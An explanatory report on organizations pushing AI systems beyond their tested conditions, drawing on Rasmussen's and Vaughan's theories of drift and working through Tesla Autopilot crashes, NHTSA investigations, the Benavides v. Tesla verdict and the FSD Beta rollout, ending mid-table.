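# Organizational pressure to use AI beyond its tested conditions: cases from driving, medicine and content moderation

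## What it means to use an AI system outside its tested conditions

Developers test an AI system on particular data, in particular places and under particular human supervision, and the results hold for those circumstances. The system's *validated operating envelope* is the set of conditions, users, tasks and level of human supervision under which someone has tested it and found it acceptable. For example, if a lane-keeping system has done well in tests on motorways in daylight but hasn't been tested on country roads at night, using it there takes it outside its envelope. It may also do well there, but there is no evidence that it will until someone tests it.

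An AI system's tested conditions cover the whole arrangement in which it is used, not only its software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a specific configuration, range of tasks, environment, division of authority and body of evidence. If the configuration or tasks change materially, the old evidence cannot be assumed to hold. On that view, a software update can take a driving system outside its tested conditions even if the car stays on the same road.

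### The envelope in driving, medicine and moderation

Carmakers define an *operational design domain* (ODD), which sets out the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design a driving system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the industry's common vocabulary. Aviation has since borrowed the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers use the term loosely, for anything from the conditions they ideally expect to the conditions they can specify. It adds that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the domain in full. An ODD therefore describes the conditions a system is designed for, and testing may not have covered all of them.

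SAE's vocabulary also sorts driving features into levels. At Level 2 (partial driving automation), the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road at all times. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic-jam assist on a freeway as an example and notes that the driver must be ready to take control with or without warning. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is on, though at Level 3 a human must still take over on request. At Level 4, no human has to take over while the system is within its ODD. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than vehicles because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. A higher level does not necessarily mean that a feature works in a wider range of conditions. For example, a Level 4 shuttle might be confined to one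 campus, while a Level 2 feature works on every motorway in the country.

In medicine, the corresponding statement is the *intended use*, which specifies the purpose, patients and users for which a regulator clears a product or a maker sells it. A program cleared to help radiologists find bleeding in adults' head scans is not cleared for children's scans or for use by a clerk. If software takes questions in ordinary language, any user can go outside its intended use by typing a question. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a diagnosis from a clinical research platform's assistant, which is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. Even a medically correct answer could breach regulatory limits.

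No regulator approves moderation classifiers before they are sold. A moderation classifier scores posts by how likely they are to break a platform's rules, and its tested conditions have three main parts: the language of the posts, the policy category (such as nudity or hate speech), and the *threshold*, the score above which the platform flags a post or acts on it. Good results on English hate speech give little reason to trust the same classifier on Burmese hate speech or English satire.

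### Three ways of exceeding it

The most familiar way is to use the system in **new conditions**, such as on other roads or with other patients or languages. This changes how often the system is wrong. One example is using Tesla Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Each time another hospital starts using Epic's prediction scores, it may also be using them in new conditions. In health care this problem is called dataset shift, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the shift between development and clinical practice as well documented.

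An organization can also use a system outside its tested conditions by reducing human supervision, even if it changes nothing else. If a hospital tested a tool with a nurse checking each alert, the test measured the tool and the nurse together. Without the nurse, the tool makes the same mistakes, but more of them reach the patient.

The third way is to attach more consequence to the same output. This is easy to miss because neither the software nor its error rate has to change. A score that puts urgent scans at the top of a radiologist's queue does limited harm when it is wrong, since the radiologist eventually reads every scan. If the same score decides which scans go unread, each error does far more harm, and the people who accepted the error rate did so only for ordering the queue. One decision can combine these changes. For example, a platform that stops sending flagged posts to reviewers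 and deletes them automatically has both cut supervision and raised the stakes.

People the organization does not control also use AI systems outside their tested conditions. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor is misusing the car. The case is different when the organization permits the use (it knows about it and could easily block it, but does not), encourages it through advertising or targets, or requires it through quotas or staffing that leaves no other way to finish the work. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) groups both kinds as "use-case bias", which covers developers who reuse a system beyond its intended population as well as users who misunderstand what it can do. This category is too broad for deciding who is responsible. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a reason to be careful when assigning responsibility. Workers practically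 never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke one, often by doing what everybody did.

### Scores, thresholds and the share of alerts that are right

Many of these systems return a score, and the usual measure of its quality is the *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because the AUC measures how well the model ranks people, a hospital cannot use it alone to set an alert threshold or predict how many alerts will be correct.

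Once someone sets a threshold, two further numbers follow. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that raise an alert, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that do not. Staff who answer the alerts care most about a third number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of alerts that are correct. That one depends heavily on how common the condition is. Take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and apply it to 1,000 people in two places:

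| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 160 | 16 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 of 240, about 67% | 16 of 114, about 14% |

The first site gets two correct alerts for every false one. The second gets about six false alerts for every correct one, and staff there may reasonably start to ignore them. The AUC is the same at both sites because it measures how often a case scores higher than a non-case, which doesn't depend on how common cases are. Raising the alert threshold would remove some false alerts but miss more true cases.

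Plain accuracy has the same weakness. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose pictures are 90% cats reports 94% accuracy, while one whose pictures are 90% dogs reports 86%. The German ratio of cats to dogs would give 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither had a sample that matched the place of use. These examples are also optimistic because they assume the system's error rate for each group stays fixed. When a system moves to a new hospital or country, those error rates often change as well, which is why researchers ask for *external validation*, a test on data from places or people not used to build the model.

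### Rasmussen: cost and workload push toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, offered a general explanation of why organizations go beyond what they have tested. He pictured work as a space bounded by economic failure, by a workload that people cannot bear, and by the point where performance stops being acceptable and accidents can happen. Management creates a "cost gradient" away from economic failure and workers find an "effort gradient" away from overload, and both lead toward the third boundary. Ordinary variation in how people do a job, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules, lets them discover cheaper and easier ways to do it. The likely result is "a systematic migration toward the boundary of functionally acceptable performance".

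Safety measures can hide this movement, because a well-designed workplace has several layers of defence and nothing visible happens when someone skips one. The safety of the shortcut then depends on other people, perhaps in other departments, having kept up their own layers. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had set its passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking procedure. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect.

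Applied to AI, the model predicts that use will widen in small steps, that each step will save money or effort, and that duplicate checks such as a second reader or a review queue will be cut back early. A single large expansion deliberately ordered by senior management would count against the model. So would an expansion that made the work more expensive and harder, or an organization under heavy cost pressure whose practice stayed the same for years with nothing holding it back. This last test is hard to apply because Rasmussen allowed that safety campaigns create a "counter gradient", so a defender of the model can always suppose that one was at work. A fair test therefore requires measuring the pressures separately from the drift. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) explains that this is hard for software because many of the useful signals, such as effort and remaining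 margin, are shares of a total whose parts change as engineers rebuild the system.

Rasmussen was doubtful about just widening the safety margin, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He preferred to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it.

### Vaughan: how a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in detail. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal the joints of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the booster contractor, Morton Thiokol, used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was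 36°F, which was outside the tested conditions.

A presidential commission described managers who broke safety rules to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she began with the same view but found that the three most controversial apparent violations all complied with NASA's rules. The commission had been angry, for instance, that a manager kept "waiving" a launch constraint, which it took to mean ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review.

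Working through the booster decisions from 1977 on, Vaughan found a sequence that repeated. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and came back, and that success became a precedent for accepting the next damage. This is the *normalization of deviance*. Vaughan gives it three causes:

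- The engineers and managers built up a shared belief, launch by launch, that the risk was acceptable.
- Compromises between safety, cost and schedule were ordinary professional practice for both groups.
- The organization's structure filtered what people knew. Day-long arguments over thick packages of charts shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the top review.

If Vaughan's account fits a case, records should show staff noting anomalies, analysing them and accepting them, using each acceptance to justify the next. The people involved should have believed at the time that they were following the rules. Documents would count against the account if they showed that decision-makers recognized a use was outside the system's limits, weighed the gain against the harm and went ahead, or took steps to hide it. Organizational researchers call that alternative explanation the "amoral calculator".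 Vaughan's account would also not fit a first use outside the limits with no history of tolerated warnings.

Diane Vaughan argues that misconduct does not explain the Challenger launch, but her argument has a gap, since managers can follow every procedure and still knowingly take a risk. Her stronger evidence is that the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted the O-ring erosion. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who objected most vigorously, still disliked her account, saying "You make us sound like puppets."

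Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to AI laboratories in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They add the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and stress two further mechanisms: false assurance from past success and weakened independent oversight. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure, and their sample omits organizations that drifted and then pulled back.

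### Monitors, gates and outside authority

*Usage gating* makes a function available only under set conditions, such as a particular location, an entry in the user's record or a permit. A *geofence* is a gate based on a map. A clinical assistant that refuses to answer diagnostic questions is also gated. *Envelope monitoring* happens later, checking during use whether conditions still match those of the tests.

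Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of automatic monitor and test them on software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. One kind checks the stated operating conditions, such as position or weather. Another looks for images unlike the training data, and the third looks for signs that the model is about to be wrong. None can replace the others, because a model may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. All three check only conditions, inputs or the model, so none would detect that a hospital had reassigned the nurse who used to check the alerts, or that an insurer had begun to treat an estimate as a decision. Detecting changes in how people use a system requires other methods, such as *driver monitoring* (sensors that estimate whether a driver is attending to the road) or an audit of what staff do with the output.

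To have any effect, a monitor needs a signal, a threshold, a response, a deadline and someone with authority to act. A hospital might track the share of alerts that doctors confirm each week (signal) and decide that if it falls below 30% (threshold), the alerts will be switched off (response) within two days (deadline) by order of a named physician who needs nobody else's consent (authority). Without the deadline and the authority, staff can see the problem but nobody has to act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about human intervention, which protects little when the warning comes late or when operators lack the information, time or authority to use it. The signal matters just as much because, as Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

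Agencies outside the organization can also have authority. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and the remedy may be a software update. Much of what NHTSA has published on automation is advice, however. Its *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* offers voluntary guidance for Levels 3 to 5 but does not cover Level 2, where the human driver is still supposed to be watching. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot compel anyone to follow them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices for sale for a stated intended use. None of the three agencies has authority over content moderation.

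## Tesla Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Autopilot is Tesla's name for two driver-assistance features used together. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla described the roads that suited Autopilot in the owner's manual, but its software let owners switch it on almost anywhere with clear lane markings. Two federal agencies and a Florida jury have since examined this mismatch between the manual and the software.

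### The Williston crash

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S with Autopilot on ran into the side of a truck turning left across its path. The car was doing 74 mph where the limit was 65. It went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and no collision warning sounded.

The NTSB's crash report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), divides the limits on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the software enforced, and soft constraints, which drivers could ignore. The choice of road was a soft constraint. Tesla's manual described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", and on the next page narrowed this to roads with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic. US-27A, where the driver died, has four lanes and a median, but side roads meet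 it at ordinary junctions. Most Americans would call it a highway, so an owner could have read the manual and still thought Autopilot was suitable there.

The software sorted roads by type, using satellite positioning and commercial map data. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. Tesla could therefore have used this information to make Autopilot unavailable on some roads, but used it to set maximum speeds instead. To prevent this crash, Tesla would have had to block Autopilot on all roads that did not meet the stricter description in its manual, not just on "non-preferred" roads.

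The type of road mattered because Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. After the crash, NHTSA ran track tests on a Model S and a comparable Mercedes. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing or turning across its path. None of the carmakers that NHTSA asked had designed its automatic braking for such crossings in cars up to the 2016 model year, and the agency found no defect. The tests gave some support for using Autopilot where all traffic runs the same way, but they were evidence against relying on it on roads with junctions.

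The driver had also stopped supervising. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded a chime six times, and each time he touched the wheel and the warnings stopped.

The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. It concluded that the risk of misuse would remain until such systems could be used only in the conditions they were designed for. It recommended that six carmakers add safeguards to enforce this limit, which amounts to usage gating, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards. It also asked the carmakers for a better way to sense attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

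By then Tesla had changed Autopilot, and Mobileye, its supplier of camera technology, had ended their partnership. A September 2016 software update shortened how long drivers could go without touching the wheel. After three warnings, Autosteer shut off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The timing of the warnings now depended partly on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

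### Mountain View and the unanswered recommendation

On March 23, 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered into a concrete barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Huang had been playing a game on his phone, according to Marquette Law School, and Tesla settled the family's lawsuit just before the trial.

In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB returned to the recommendations it had made after Williston. Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo had all replied to them, but Tesla had not. Replying takes little effort and does not prove that a company's cars are safer, so the comparison is better evidence of how Tesla dealt with the NTSB than of the quality of its engineering. The NTSB could do little about Tesla's silence because it can only make recommendations. NHTSA could have done more, but Tesla maintains that NHTSA rejected the recommendations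 in a June 2020 letter.

A geofence limiting Autopilot to the kinds of road recommended in Tesla's manual would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because Huang was on a freeway, where Tesla recommended using it. Only a better check on his attention, or a system that steered correctly at that spot, could have helped.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas on Autopilot that had hit emergency vehicles stopped at earlier crashes. It had more data than the NTSB had in 2016 because its Standing General Order of June 2021 required carmakers to report crashes involving Level 2 and more automated systems, including those in which the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order depends on companies to report fully, and NHTSA later opened a separate inquiry into Tesla's compliance, according to Electrek's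 *Tesla is under NHTSA probe for not properly reporting crashes*.

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22002). The opening document, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), is the best source for separating crashes outside Autopilot's design conditions from crashes caused by inattention within them. NHTSA closely examined 191 crashes and excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or because the evidence was unclear. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver did not respond adequately. In about a quarter, the main factor was the use of Autopilot in conditions Tesla warned about in the manual, such as rain, snow, ice or roads with crossing traffic.

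That quarter only roughly measures the harm from unsuitable roads. It includes crashes in bad weather on good roads, but it may leave out some crashes on unsuitable ones. NHTSA sorted crashes by their main factor, so it could have put a crash involving an inattentive driver on a country road in the other group. The Williston crash would have fitted both groups.

The 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles are easier to classify as failures of supervision, because all of them happened on controlled-access highways, the right type of road for Autopilot. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of these crashes. The cars were checking for hands on the wheel, as Tesla had designed them to, and all 11 drivers had their hands there. None took evasive action between five and two seconds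 before impact. Nine received no warning about their attention until the last minute of the drive, and four of those nine received none at all.

NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, it drew on video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, which came in through the reporting order over the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and on video and logs for some of the crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that it set aside 489 of the 956, mostly because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

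| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Relation to Autopilot's design conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle | 211 | 13 | Suitable and unsuitable roads, with no published split |
| The car lost grip and left the road | 145 | 0 | Outside Tesla's advice on road surface |
| The driver switched off the steering without realizing it and left the road | 111 | 0 | Mainly confusion about whether Autosteer was on |

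The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. Some followed the same pattern as the Williston crash. In July 2023, a Model Y was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia, when it hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

To test whether that was generally true, NHTSA's analysts measured how long each hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. They could do this for 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the more detailed review. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten, and for less than two seconds in only 8. In a related analysis of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met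 Tesla's own requirements for showing they were paying attention. Eight years after the Williston crash, NHTSA reached the same conclusion as the NTSB, that drivers can pass a check that their hands are on the wheel while looking elsewhere.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but had weak checks on the driver. When a driver tried to correct the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control.

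The investigation showed that drivers on Autopilot repeatedly failed to react to hazards in plain view. However, it covered only the 956 crashes that somebody reported, and NHTSA did not compare them with the number of miles driven. It therefore cannot show whether Autopilot users crash more often than other drivers, or more often on unsuitable roads than on freeways.

### Recall 23V838 and the inquiry into the fix

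Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, after discussing these findings with NHTSA several times. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver when Autosteer was switched on, when it was used outside controlled-access highways and when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs. Teslarati reports that Tesla could eventually suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were in charge. The type of road now affected how closely the car checked the driver, but Tesla still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for.

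On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists its reasons:

- Updated cars had been in 20 crashes of the types identified in EA22002.
- Preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns.
- One part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.
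- Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

The optional part was how drivers switched Autopilot on. CBT News explains that they could choose between one pull of the stalk and two. With one pull, it is clearer whether Autosteer is on, because the same action starts both the steering and the cruise control. But the single pull was not the default, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

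In May 2024 NHTSA sent Tesla an 18-page letter demanding data. Its testers had covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is stronger evidence against the remedy than the 20 crashes, because some crashes were bound to happen among two million cars over several months even if the update had made them rarer.

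By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the software works. RQ24009 appears to be still open more than two and a half years after it began, with no published finding.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The Key Largo crash led to the first large jury verdict on whether Tesla should have restricted Autopilot. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from Boca Raton, a trip of about 100 miles. The last part was on Card Sound Road, an unlit, undivided two-lane road where people often stopped on the roadside. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph because the road was not a highway, so McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

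The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The agreed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). While McGee was reaching for the phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert.

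Tesla had evidence before the crash that McGee misused the system. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot back on. On the final trip he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use.

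The plaintiffs were Angulo and a representative of Benavides's estate. Judge Beth Bloom threw out their claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, and let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. They alleged three defects in the design:

- Tesla let McGee use Autopilot on Card Sound Road instead of restricting it to suitable roads.
- It checked his attention through his hands on the wheel instead of with a camera.
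- Its automatic braking did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane.

On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, about $59 million for Benavides and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33% of that, or about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The 33% covers everything the jury held against Tesla, so it does not show how much weight the jurors gave to the missing road restriction.

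Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla and want the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

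Part of Tesla's appeal concerns how to calculate the cap on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap should be based only on its own share of the compensatory damages. That would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to no more than its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

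### Tesla's defence

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. The evidence against him is strong. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. He also testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, even with Autopilot on. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla (2025) calls him "reckless in the extreme" and says that carmakers do not insure the world against such drivers.

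McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit. Tesla's best technical argument is that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake. But Autopilot was still on, because both sides agreed that it stays on while the driver presses the pedal up to 20% of the way, and that McGee never pressed it further. The car kept steering, which allowed him to look away from the road for so long. The two sides disputed whether its automatic braking was still available.

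Tesla also argues that its design was as good as any in 2019. Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it, and Tesla says the plaintiffs' experts could not name a comparable car of that year with all three features they wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that ordinary buyers would not have expected those features, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause a rear-end collision.

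This argument is persuasive on braking but weaker on driver cameras and geofencing. The NTSB had described a camera in the 2018 Cadillac CT6 that tracked the driver's head, and that car's Super Cruise system worked only on mapped, divided highways. So at least one competitor had both features before Tesla built McGee's car. That does not make them standard across the industry, which is how the Chamber frames the question, but it shows that they were feasible.

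The hardest question for the plaintiffs was whether restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have prevented the crash. Their own experts accepted that a restriction would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. One expert, Mary Cummings, argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent because he thought it would make up for his lapses. She also thought the 2023 recall update would probably have prevented the crash, because his 23 strikeouts would have led it to suspend his use of Autopilot. Her inference is reasonable, but she could not know what McGee would have done if he had had to steer. Tesla calls the experts' evidence on causation speculation.

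Tesla also says the trial was unfair because the jury heard about other crashes, about predictions by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and about its handling of data from McGee's car. It points out that before the trial, Bloom had found no bad faith in how it handled the data. But in October 2025, according to Electrek, she sanctioned Tesla for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case.

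Tesla argues that features such as Autopilot may embolden a few reckless drivers but protect many more, and that large verdicts will discourage carmakers from offering them. It has published figures that appear to show far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it. If those figures were sound, restricting Autopilot could cause more deaths than it prevented.

NHTSA found serious gaps in Tesla's crash data. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device goes off, but airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to police. It may also miss a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks the antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not recorded. If Tesla undercounts crashes with and without Autopilot in the same way, its comparison of the two may still be fair for airbag crashes, but it leaves out less severe ones.

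The comparison also favors Autopilot if owners follow the manual, because most Autopilot miles are then on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. A fair comparison would use miles driven on the same types of road, in similar weather and by similar drivers. It would also report results separately for roads with junctions, such as Card Sound Road, since a good record on freeways doesn't show that Autopilot is safe there.

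### Why Tesla left Autopilot available

Tesla's software was already identifying road types in 2016, so a lack of technology does not explain why the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Ignorance of the risk does not explain it either, at least after September 2017, when the NTSB sent Tesla its recommendations.

The clearest explanation on record for why Tesla did not enforce the manual's road limits is its argument in the Benavides case. Tesla argued that the driver of a Level 2 system decides when it is appropriate to switch it on, and that a system's design conditions can be "quite varied and multi-faceted". On this view, the road limits are advice to a responsible adult. SAE's guidance does give the driver that responsibility, but it does not stop a carmaker from adding restrictions, and Tesla already enforced others, such as the 45 mph cap and the seat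 belt requirement. Tesla also gave this explanation in a lawsuit, so it may not have been the reason at the time.

Another possible reason is that Tesla expected human supervision to become unnecessary soon, as Musk's public statements suggest. In 2016 Musk described autonomous driving as "basically a solved problem". Two days before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that within about a year human intervention would make driving less safe. A company that believed this might see little point in working on a restriction it would soon remove. But none of these remarks was about restricting Autopilot by road, so the connection is an inference.

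Commercial motives are also plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect too. McGee said he bought the car because he thought its driving package would help with his commute, and a road restriction would have switched Autosteer off for the last part of that commute. Musk acknowledged that Tesla used customers' data to improve Autopilot, and wider use produces more varied data. Tesla also had reason to know that some drivers misunderstood the product. In a survey it commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

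Before the trial, Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had acted recklessly "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit", as Fortune (2025) reported. This was not a finding about Tesla's motive, because at that stage a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and decide only whether a jury could accept it. The jury later awarded punitive damages, but it could have done so because it thought Tesla had ignored a known danger, whatever Tesla's reason. The evidence described in the district court's order includes no memo or testimony in which a Tesla manager considered restricting the roads where Autopilot could be used and decided against it.

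Without such a record, it is hard to choose between the two theories of how organizations exceed their limits. Rasmussen's theory of gradual migration fits poorly, because drivers could already use Autopilot on unsuitable roads in 2016 and Tesla later tightened its checks. Vaughan's theory of normalization of deviance fits somewhat better, because after a serious warning Tesla adjusted the alerts but still let drivers use Autopilot on those roads. But her theory depends on what people inside the company believed at the time, and the public evidence is mostly what Tesla's lawyers and chief executive told outsiders.

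## Tesla Full Self-Driving: wider access and a monitor for poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver-assistance package that does what Autopilot does and also responds to traffic lights, makes turns and follows a route through city streets. Like Autopilot, it is a Level 2 system. Tesla now calls it "FSD (Supervised)".

Tesla handled FSD's limits differently from Autopilot's. For just over a year, it used a driving score to decide which owners could join the test version, FSD Beta. It also wrote software to detect when the car's cameras had poor visibility, which is a form of envelope monitoring. Tesla later stopped using the score, and NHTSA is investigating whether the monitor works.

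### From 2,000 testers to 400,000

About 2,000 drivers had FSD Beta before Tesla introduced its "Safety Score", according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. In late September 2021 Tesla added a button that let owners who had paid for FSD request the beta. Tesla then reviewed their driving for seven days and calculated a score, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.32.22 Software Update Debuts FSD Beta Button, 'Safety Score'* (2021). The score was based on forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and how often the car had shut off its driver assistance because the driver was not paying attention. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021) explains that Tesla used data from its other cars to combine these factors into a predicted crash rate, which it converted into a score out of 100.

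Musk planned to admit about 1,000 owners with perfect safety scores, wait several days "to see how it goes", and then admit those with scores of 99 and below. He delayed the release a few days because of "last minute concerns", and it began on October 11 (Loveday, 2021, *Tesla Starts FSD Beta Rollout To Drivers With Top Safety Scores*). Tesla warned the new users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

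Tesla then lowered the required score in stages to 80 and finally dropped the requirement (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla FSD Beta now available to anyone in North America*). MobileSyrup (2022) gives the number of users in September 2022.

| Date | Who could use FSD Beta | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2021 | Employees and selected owners | 2,000 |
| October 11, 2021 | Also owners who scored 100 over 100 miles | 1,000 more planned |
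| By March 2022 | Also owners with lower scores | 10,000 |
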